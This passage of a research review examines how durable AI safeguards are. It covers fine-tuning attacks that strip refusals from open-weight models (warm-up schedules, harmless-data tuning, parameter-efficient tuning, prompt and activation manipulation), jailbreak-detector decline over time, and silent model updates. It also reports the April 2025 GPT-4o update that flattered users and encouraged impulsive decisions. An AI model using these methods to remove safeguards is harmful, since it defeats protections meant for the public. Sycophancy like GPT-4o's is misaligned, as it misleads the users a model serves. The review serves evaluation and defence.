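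The finished model scored 24% on the biology questions, about the same as guessing. The researchers then ran 28 attacks on it, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. Afterwards it scored 31% on average, while models with four other safeguards scored 57% to 60%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 67% to 55%. Even so, a safeguard trained only against 64-step attacks seemed to withstand attacks more than 15 times as long.

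In the abstract of their August 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove such safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract of the 2025 conference version. The preprint also reports, though neither abstract mentions it, that TAR did not withstand the two of the 28 attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning. This method trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole model.

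The average hides those two attacks. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two brought it back to 70%, the average would be 31%, which sounds like a success even though an attacker would use one of the two that work.

### Running the same attack again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, running each five times and changing only the random order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of the attacks had no effect and the third raised the score to about 45%. Some of the new runs gave similar results, but for all three attacks, the best of the five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

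Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, an earlier safeguard. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test code didn't shuffle the examples, so there was no randomness in the result. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At two of the three, the worst of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

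Random variation matters more here than for metal, because an attacker can start again from the same file and keep the best result. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Metal specimens break at different times partly because they have different hidden flaws, whereas every copy of a model is identical, so all the variation comes from how the tester trains it.

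Other changes to the test mattered too:

- **Training software.** A widely used training program removed both safeguards more reliably than the developers' own programs did.
- **Warm-up.** Many training runs begin with very small changes to the weights and gradually increase them. With a longer warm-up, followed by a gradual decrease, the attack on TAR consistently recovered most of the lost knowledge, at the same computing cost.
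- **Harmless data.** Fine-tuning TAR on text that contained no weapons knowledge also recovered most of its score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples, repeated 25 times, were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour.
- **Question format.** An earlier version of the TAR model got about 25% when testers asked the questions in the standard format. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45%, without any further training.

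The results with harmless data suggest that the model never lost the knowledge, because text on other subjects could not have restored it. TAR's developers later released a version that did badly in both question formats, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 5% on school maths problems, compared with 74% for the original model.

The effect of warm-up makes it hard to treat training as fatigue. Qi and colleagues found that the first few steps of an ordinary attack on TAR changed the weights enormously, which probably wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Starting more gently, with warm-up, avoided this, and the attack worked. On an S-N curve, a part lasts longer under a smaller load, but here the smaller load removed the safeguard. The step count is also misleading, because if the first few steps of an attack ruin the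 model, surviving 1,000 steps is hardly better evidence of durability than surviving 50.

Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined attacker.

### Measuring the whole decline

A test that measures safety only before and after training can't distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 450. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, address this by testing the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is the share of the biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. They multiply the two at each step t and add up the results over the whole attack of T steps:

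TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

They call this the tamper resistance integral. Their published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they evidently divided the total by the number of steps, giving an average.

Suppose two models both start with a safety of 0.75 and end with 0.35, and their capability stays at 0.6 throughout.

| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
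| Safety of model A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Safety of model B | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The product of safety and capability is 0.45 before a model fails, averages 0.33 over the 100 steps in which it fails, and is 0.21 afterwards. Model A therefore scores (4 × 0.45 + 0.33)/5 = 0.43 and model B scores (0.33 + 4 × 0.21)/5 = 0.23, although a test of only the end points would give them the same score.

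Multiplying by capability stops a developer from getting a high score by ruining the model. TAR came last of 11 models because its average capability was only 0.144, despite an average safety of 0.917. The safety figure is also suspicious, because it means the model got about 8% of the questions right, far below the 25% that guessing would give. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

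The integral has a serious weakness as a measure of how long a safeguard lasts, because it doesn't show when a model crossed the safety threshold. In the example, model B scores 0.21 at every test after it fails, while a model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.15 would score only 0.135, although it is useless to an attacker. A model that never learned much biology can also get a good score without a safeguard, because it gets the questions wrong.

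Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that their metric captures intrinsic properties of a model because the rankings changed little when they varied the attack. But they varied only the training data, using four attack datasets, and, on one model, the batch size. They kept the learning rate fixed and always trained the whole model, so they left out the parameter-efficient attacks that TAR's developers already knew would succeed. Even halving the batch size from 8 to 4 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. Four models in the ranking, including this one, score between 0.297 and 0.321, so a shift of that size is enough to reorder them.

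### Searching for the worst recipe

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, took the opposite approach by searching for the recipe that does the most damage. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Eight of the nine involve fine-tuning, including two that use only harmless data. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 recipes, for a total of 40 × 8 × 21 = 6,720 training runs. The learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 and the number of steps ranged from 16 to 1,024.

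They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They counted only recipes that reduced the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could pick a recipe that makes a model compliant but useless. Qwen3-8B's general test score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the search had no such limit.

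All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, and undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection. TAR reduced the worst case by 0.12, but its general test score was 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The reduction may overstate TAR's protection, because the list of settings in the search doesn't include warm-up.

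Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. When they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. None of the defences they tuned brought the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. A developer could therefore accurately report that Booster protects this model well, as long as the report specified the weak attack.

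This helps explain a pattern that Hossain and colleagues cite from a review by Casper and others. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

TamperBench doesn't measure steps to failure either, because its search adjusts the number of steps along with other settings. It is closer to an engineering strength test than a fatigue test. It also covers only safeguards that rely on refusal. A model whose developer removed dangerous material from the training data might withstand more training, because an attacker would have to teach it the subject.

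### Failure at step zero

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that people who run a model on their own computers also control its instructions, the opening words of its replies and its internal activity. In tests on three models, manipulating the prompts or the internal activity substantially increased harmful responses without changing the weights. One of the models had been trained for safety from the start, and another had a safeguard designed to make it destroy itself under harmful fine-tuning.

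A tester who counts only training steps would miss this second failure mechanism. They could truthfully report that a safeguard survived 5,000 steps even if a user could get past it in an afternoon without training anything. The paper recommends testing prompts, internal activity and weights before releasing a model. If any attack without training succeeds, a determined attacker needs zero training steps to get past the safeguard, regardless of the fine-tuning results.

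### What a "steps to failure" figure describes

The number of training steps a safeguard survives depends on both the model and the training recipe. The model matters, since the same programming recipe lowered refusals by 64.5 points in one model and 0.3 in another. But the recipe can matter just as much, as the repeated attacks on TAR showed. The life of a metal part likewise depends on both the alloy and the stress. Engineers can still describe the alloy with an S-N curve, because stress can be measured on a single scale and life falls as it rises. A training recipe has many settings, and nobody has found a single scale of severity that combines them.

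Even the number of training steps is an ambiguous measure, because a step with a batch of 64 examples covers eight times as much data as a step with a batch of 8. One of the 1,000-step attacks that Qi and colleagues reran used 64,000 examples, counting repeats, while a 500-step TamperTest attack uses 4,000. Published figures should include at least the number of examples along with the number of steps.

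One way to get a figure that depends less on a single recipe is to take the shortest life over a stated set of recipes, R:

N_min(R) = the smallest N(r) for any recipe r in R,

where N(r) is the number of steps to failure with recipe r. If three recipes remove a safeguard after 900, 400 and 60 steps, N_min is 60. If somebody then finds a recipe that takes 20, it drops to 20. Adding recipes can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged, so a search gives an upper limit on how long the safeguard lasts against an attacker. Aviation regulators require the opposite for turbine disks, a lower limit that the part will very probably exceed.

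Qi and colleagues suggest a comparison with burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools, but a buyer knows what was tested. A similar rating for a model would have to specify the set of recipes, the threshold for failure and how much capability the attacker must preserve.

The evidence so far suggests that a rating against deliberate attacks should draw on a fairly wide set of tests. These should include full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, harmful and harmless data, learning rates spanning a factor of 1,000, as in TamperBench, and several warm-up schedules and batch sizes. Testers should use well-established training software, repeat each promising recipe with at least five random orders, and check the result with several question formats and benchmarks. They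 should also include attacks without training and report the worst result. Repeating every TamperBench run five times would take 33,600 runs, so it makes sense to search broadly first and repeat only the recipes that come close to breaking the safeguard.

Durability tests are better suited to accidental damage, because ordinary customers don't search for the training recipe that does the most harm. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service could draw 300 past jobs at random, with the customers' permission, and run each one on a new model. If none of them pushed refusals below the threshold, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate for such jobs below 1%, with 95% confidence. The developer would need no acceleration factor, because it can run each job in full. The result would cover only jobs like those in the sample, so a customer with unusual data should still test the finished model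 with questions from its own field. A general test can miss damage there, as with the credit-risk assistant, which would have passed one with a loss of only 4 points.

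## How fast do models and safeguards decline as the world changes?

Distribution drift is the change over time in a model's inputs and in the correct answers to them. It affects a deployed model much as weather affects paint. Engineers can measure the dose of ultraviolet light that paint receives, but nobody has a comparable way to measure drift, so researchers mostly plot a model's errors against calendar time.

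### How conventional models aged

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure what they called "AI aging". They paired four conventional types of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) with each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. The models predicted numbers such as the next day's temperature in Basel, flight delays at 15 American airports, waits at a hospital's outpatient clinics and the closing prices of 11 stocks.

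For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from T days later. They then calculated the relative error,

E(T) = (mean squared error at age T) / (mean squared error when new),

so a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They reported decline in 91% of the pairs. The paper doesn't say how large a rise counted as decline, which makes that figure hard to interpret. The 20,000 deployments are also far from independent, because they all draw on the same few years of data. One freak winter in Basel would turn up in thousands of them.

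The shapes of the curves are more informative than the 91%. In some pairs the error rose at most linearly, and occasionally came back down. In others it stayed close to 1 for a long time and then rose sharply. On one of the weather datasets, a neural network worked well for about a year before its error climbed, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other pairs the typical error hardly moved but the gap between the better and worse deployments widened, so bad predictions became more common without showing up in the average.

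Gradual decline is easy to extrapolate. If the error grows by 2% of its starting value each month, a few months of data are enough to predict that it will double after 50 months. But if a model works for a year and then breaks, the first twelve months of data are flat, and a line fitted to them predicts that the model will last forever. Measuring that year more precisely doesn't help, because there is no decline in it to measure. If the spread of errors widens over time, the tester has to track the worst results as well as the average, as regulators do for turbine disks.

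Some of the errors also rose and fell over 365 days, even where the original data had no visible seasons. A tester who measured only the rising half of a cycle would mistake it for rapid aging. Telling seasonal cycles from aging takes at least a full year of data, which is most of a typical hosted model's service life.

Not all models decline. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use across 16 time series from computers. In most cases the forecasts stayed about as accurate as at the start, and only some got steadily worse.

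### Is drift enough to explain the decline?

Vela and colleagues claim that data drift can't explain the decline on its own, and that the true causes of the decline lie in the models. They chose datasets without abrupt changes, and some models failed on the same data while others didn't.

This evidence supports only the weaker claim that drift causes the decline and the choice of model determines how much decline a given drift causes. Drift is the cause because, apart from chance, a frozen model's error can change only if the cases it is given change.

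Drift can also be invisible when each variable is plotted separately. Suppose the input x is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, and the correct answer y always equals x. A model learns this rule and makes no errors. The next year the rule flips, so that y = −x. Both x and y are still +1 half the time, so a plot of either looks the same as before, but the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 4. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, but that check would have missed this kind of flip.

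They also warn that a model can become less fair as it ages, but their evidence compares models trained at different dates rather than tracking one model over time.

Their practical advice holds up better: the absence of a drift alarm doesn't prove that a model still works. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. In its second test window, the share of its warnings that were wrong rose sharply, and the usual drift indicators didn't explain why.

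One way to diagnose a decline is to see which repair works. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested an anomaly detector in an industrial test plant. The detector, trained on data from 2015, raised more and more false alarms on data from later years. Resetting the alarm threshold can be enough when only the range of the inputs has shifted, but here retraining was more reliable, which suggested that the plant itself now behaved differently.

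### A jailbreak detector over ten months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of a fixed AI safeguard over calendar time in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They then trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and ran it on the rest. The detector missed 0.2% of the attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

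Retraining largely prevented this decline. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on all the labels so far, without checking them by hand. With the threshold set to flag one in 1,000 harmless requests, this version caught 99.7% of attacks over the whole period. A version retrained on human labels caught the same share, while the detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

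Training a detector on its own labels works only if it already recognizes most of the new attacks, so the method depends on slow drift and an accurate initial detector. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of attacks at a looser false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% with human labels. It caught far fewer of two kinds of attack that were not in the data, both generated by a computer searching for effective wording. Among those that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Piet and colleagues built a second detector for these attacks, which takes the suspected jailbreak out of a prompt, attaches it to ten known harmful requests and checks whether a model now answers them. This detector caught 51% and 79%, respectively.

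About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in this experiment are simulated uses of just 76 prompts, so their dates are estimates. The prompts came from a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers had 188 archived snapshots of the votes, interpolated the days between, and drew ten jailbreaks a day at random. Half the draws favoured prompts with many votes, and half favoured prompts that were gaining votes quickly. This is a reasonable guess at what people were using, but it isn't a record of attacks on a real service. With so few distinct prompts, one popular new prompt that the detector didn't recognize could account for much of a month's misses. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, so the measured decline doesn't include the effect of attackers adapting.

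The starting figure is also uncertain. The data contain an average of about 390 attacks a month, so a miss rate of 0.2% is roughly one missed attack. Suppose a developer extrapolates from only the first and last figures to estimate the miss rate after another nine months. If misses rise by the same number of percentage points each month, the estimate is 10.8%. If the odds of a miss grow by a constant factor each month, it is 63%. The second method would give 25% if the detector's initial miss rate were 1%, which is possible given only one miss in about 390 attacks.

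*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines trends over time in WildChat, a dataset of nearly a million dated conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Users' messages did not become more toxic or more complex. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, apart from a small rise in the last month of the data. The researchers attributed both the drop and the rise to model updates.

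They concluded that the supposed arms race between attackers and defenders has limits. But a new jailbreak can get past a detector that wasn't trained on it without being more complex than older ones, so their result is compatible with the decline that Piet and colleagues measured. The models also changed during the study, so the result can't show how a frozen safeguard would have performed. It does suggest that ordinary people's attacks don't become steadily more sophisticated, which is a reason not to assume that misses must keep growing at the same rate.

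### Filters for hateful and toxic posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation tools on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022.

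Most of that fall probably comes from a change in the mix of posts, although it looks like a gradual decline in the model. Another model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly labelled a post as hateful, and its score for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that called everything harmless would get these scores if the share of harmless posts rose from about 50% to 71%. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of a model's alarms, so its F1 score falls even if it distinguishes posts as well as before. If the shares did change that much, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, but wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022. That is still a decline, but a much smaller one than the fall in its F1 score.

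The horizontal axis also differs from the one Vela and colleagues used. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so every post in the test is older than the model. The results show that some years' posts are harder to classify than others, not that a model gets worse with age.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The researchers trained a classifier on earlier online comments and tested it on 6,500 from 2017. A general measure of how much the text had changed stood at 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked people's identity rose by 3 percentage points, and toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. Xin and colleagues reasonably conclude that general drift measures can miss changes that matter for safety. However, the classifier still caught 84.5% of the toxic comments,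 just under the 85% target used to set its threshold, so part of the rise in missed comments may reflect a larger share of toxic comments in the later sample.

### Events after the training data end

A language model's knowledge can drop off sharply for events after its training data ends. *TiEBe* (2025) tested several models on notable events. Their accuracy was fairly steady for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, about when their training data ended. A curve fitted to the first eight years would not have predicted the drop. Most of the models also refused more questions about the last period, which is much safer than inventing an answer about, for example, a drug that regulators have since withdrawn.

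The rate of decline also differs between generations of models. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about statutes, describes results on the FreshBench benchmark in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on later events. A decline curve measured on last year's model may therefore underestimate how fast this year's model will decline.

Current products largely avoid the problem when they can look things up. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked commercial chatbots about the day's news for 14 days. They answered 88% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%, but 14 days is too short to reveal a trend. When a chatbot looks things up, its accuracy also depends on its sources, which change every day even if its weights stay the same.

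The input to many deployed models also changes every day, because the software that prepares a request often inserts the current date into the hidden instructions above the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only this date in six open models. Between two dates in 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong, and moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%. On Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date also made 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks fail.

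These switches mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy typically moved by only about 2 points. But a tester who reruns a safety test every month and sees a 2-point change can't tell whether a weaker safeguard or the new date caused it. None of the eleven evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. Fixing it makes repeated tests comparable, but it also removes something that varies in deployment. A careful tester would use one fixed date for the monthly comparison and run a separate test over a range of future dates. Testers can speed up this part of aging with almost no effort by setting the clock to a later year, such as 2029.

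### Forecasting the next score

So far, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) have come closest to testing extrapolation over calendar time, in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They ran 19 open models on 12 collections of dated questions on subjects such as patents, medical papers, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. They grouped each model's scores by the date of the questions and tried to predict the next period's score from earlier ones. They also analysed published results from LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems.

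The table shows the average error of the forecasts, in percentage points. Exponential smoothing forecasts scores using a weighted average of past scores, with more weight on recent ones. Chronos-2 is a large model trained to forecast many kinds of data.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
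| Same as the last score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Extending a straight line through past scores predicted scores a year ahead less accurately than assuming no change. The line beat that assumption one month ahead, but exponential smoothing with no trend did better still. The line's one-month advantage therefore probably came from averaging out noise in the monthly scores rather than detecting a steady decline.

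This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extrapolate a decline curve. The forecasts covered only one period ahead, but a durability test has to cover many. On LiveCodeBench, a score from 12 months earlier predicted the next month's score with more than twice the error of the latest score. The direction of change also varied by task. On newer material, two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at matching citations to scientific papers but better at answering questions about the news.

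Thomas and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety, and many of their questions were older than the models, so their results don't show how fast a safeguard weakens after release. But the results do set a standard for any forecast of safety, which should be more accurate than assuming no change.

### The missing test

Nobody has yet shown that early measurements of a safeguard can predict its later decline. In a fairly simple test, a developer would freeze a safeguard and collect requests for 24 months, with people labelling which ones were attacks and which got through. An analyst would see only the first six months of data, fit several curves to it, and record a forecast with a margin of error for each of the remaining 18 months. The analyst would then compare the forecasts with what happened and check whether they were more accurate than assuming no change. The test should cover several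 safeguards with different starting dates, because a single safeguard would prove little.

Data used to measure drift have to stay in time order. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that many published results on attack detection are invalid because the training data included samples from after the test period. If a researcher shuffles two years of jailbreaks and splits them at random, the detector trains on attacks that are supposed to be new to it in the test. Researchers can't measure drift at all with a collection that has no dates.

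Testers would also need larger samples than JailbreaksOverTime provides. To measure a 1% miss rate to within 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 4,200 labelled attacks a month, which is more than that dataset contains for all ten months.

The histories of earlier models could make up for a model's short record. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) predict a classifier's future error from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted. They learn the relationship from a handful of past models and predict a range of likely errors rather than a single number. They designed the method to decide when retraining is worth its cost, and it did this better than the alternatives on seven datasets. It is unknown whether the method would forecast a safeguard's miss rate two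 years ahead.

A second experiment would check whether artificial drift predicts real drift. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took a small step towards creating artificial drift by replacing ordinary words with recently coined synonyms. GPT-4o's verdict changed on 9.4% of the sentences, and that of Perspective API, a moderation tool, changed on 2.9%. To turn such a treatment into an acceleration factor, a tester would apply it to several new safeguards and then measure how each one declines in service. The table gives invented results for three safeguards, as percentage-point increases in the miss rate.

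| Safeguard | After the treatment | After 12 real months, case 1 | After 12 real months, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 |

In case 1, assuming a steady decline, the treatment damages every safeguard as much as 24 months of service would, so a developer could reasonably use that figure for a fourth safeguard. In case 2, it does as much damage as 8 months of service for A, 48 for B and 36 for C. The treatment would then be useless for predicting service life and would rank the safeguards wrongly.

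A harsher test doesn't solve this. Xin and colleagues also trained a classifier on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a set of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech detectors. The share of posts that were hateful but went undetected rose by 13 percentage points, about ten times the rise on the later comments in their other experiment. That ratio is not an acceleration factor, because the DynaHate posts may fool a classifier in ways that ordinary comments never will.

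A developer with good records could run the forecasting test in weeks instead of waiting two years. It could take a safeguard it froze in late 2024, run it on the requests it has logged each month since, and have people label the results. The main weakness of this replay is that the logged attackers were trying to get past the safeguards in service at the time, and they might have attacked the old one differently.

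## Does test evidence still hold after an update?

A fatigue test result applies to the design the laboratory tested. If a manufacturer switches a bracket to another alloy, the old S-N curve no longer shows how long the bracket will last, even if the part number stays the same. An update to an AI system also replaces the design, and a hosted model can be updated many times in its typical 12 to 30 months of service. Before extrapolating a test result over that period, an engineer has to know whether the result still applies to the system in service.

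### What an update can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups the possible changes by where they occur. A provider can change the model itself, by training it further or by quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. The provider can also change the software around the model without changing the weights: the system prompt, the classifiers, the tools, the documents the model can look up, how much computation it may use for a reply, or the rules that route each request to a particular model. A company's chatbot may also behave differently from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model.

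An update is silent if it affects the system's behaviour and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. Making a classifier stricter can therefore be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

A model's name doesn't fully specify its configuration. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The hosting companies Together AI and Groq both serve the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI publishes the numerical precision it uses. A safety test result from one of these services may not hold for another.

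Some changes to a deployed model are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to its API. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into replies.

### Can outsiders check which version was tested?

Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) publish about such changes. They scored each developer on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access.

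| What the developer does | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents version names that always refer to the same model | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the system in service is the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't specify which dated version produced them, although API customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025. Only Anthropic names the exact version, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version its chatbot runs.

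The zero in the last row is partly due to a demanding criterion, which requires a developer to let outsiders confirm the weights, the system prompt and the classifiers. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this is feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. But outsiders can't recalculate the hash of secret weights, so for a closed model they would still have to trust the hash the developer gives them.

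The scorecard also measures what developers disclose, not how often silent updates happen. A developer may keep excellent internal records and still score zero on verification. Its engineers could then make a sound claim about the deployed system, but a regulator or customer couldn't check it. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

Outsiders can try to detect changes by running their own tests, though six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid or may discourage this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

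### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had made the model more sycophantic, partly because the new signal weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

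Before its release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results.

A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The trial measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery, so the fault could improve the score. Testing each change separately couldn't have revealed a problem that came from combining them, either. Engineers face the same difficulty when heat and electric current together damage a component in a way that neither does alone.

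OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, then spent about a day restoring an earlier version of the model. Within five days, ChatGPT had run three configurations under one name: the update, the update with a revised prompt, and the earlier version. The rollback made earlier test results relevant again, because the weights they came from were back in use.

### New releases can be safer or less safe

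*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared older and newer models from four developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half used only text, and the other half made equivalent requests using an image. Human raters judged how harmful each response was. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

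| Older and newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19 → 27 | 9 → 27 | 30 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9 → 19 | 5 → 19 | 12 → 20 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62 → 55 | 61 → 50 | 63 → 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39 → 34 | 47 → 35 | 31 → 33 |

Attacks became more successful against the GPT and Claude models and less successful against the Pixtral and Qwen models. GPT-5 was three times as vulnerable as GPT-4o to attacks with images, but it resisted text-only attacks slightly better, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement.

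A change in raters' standards could account for part of the differences, since seventeen people rated the older models' responses and twelve rated the newer ones'. But it can't easily explain why two model families got worse while two improved. The paper's main text also gives different first-round figures for some models, though the ones in this table match the changes it reports. An attack counted as successful if the response contained any harmful content, so some of the increase may be mild cases. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may make them more useful for harmless requests.

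Some of these pairs are different products rather than strictly updates. Even so, a developer who assumed each newer model was at least as safe as the older one would have been wrong about half of the pairs.

### A classifier that depends on the model beneath it

Updating a model can stop a safeguard from working even if nobody has changed the safeguard. Some safety classifiers save computation by reading an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text, instead of the text itself. If an update changes how the model represents text, the classifier applies its old rules to numbers that now have a different meaning.

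Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic. To imitate an update, they then added random noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifier. Without noise, the classifier scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one about 85% of the time. With noise of 0.02 in each number of the embeddings, this fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

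The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 80%. An operator monitoring its confidence might not notice that it had stopped working.

However, the noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as turning each embedding by about one degree. Each embedding has a length of 1 and contains 896 numbers. Independent noise of 0.02 in every number adds up to a shift of about

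0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6,

which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports a collapse when every embedding moves in the same direction. This is surprising, because a shared shift changes all the scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their order almost intact.

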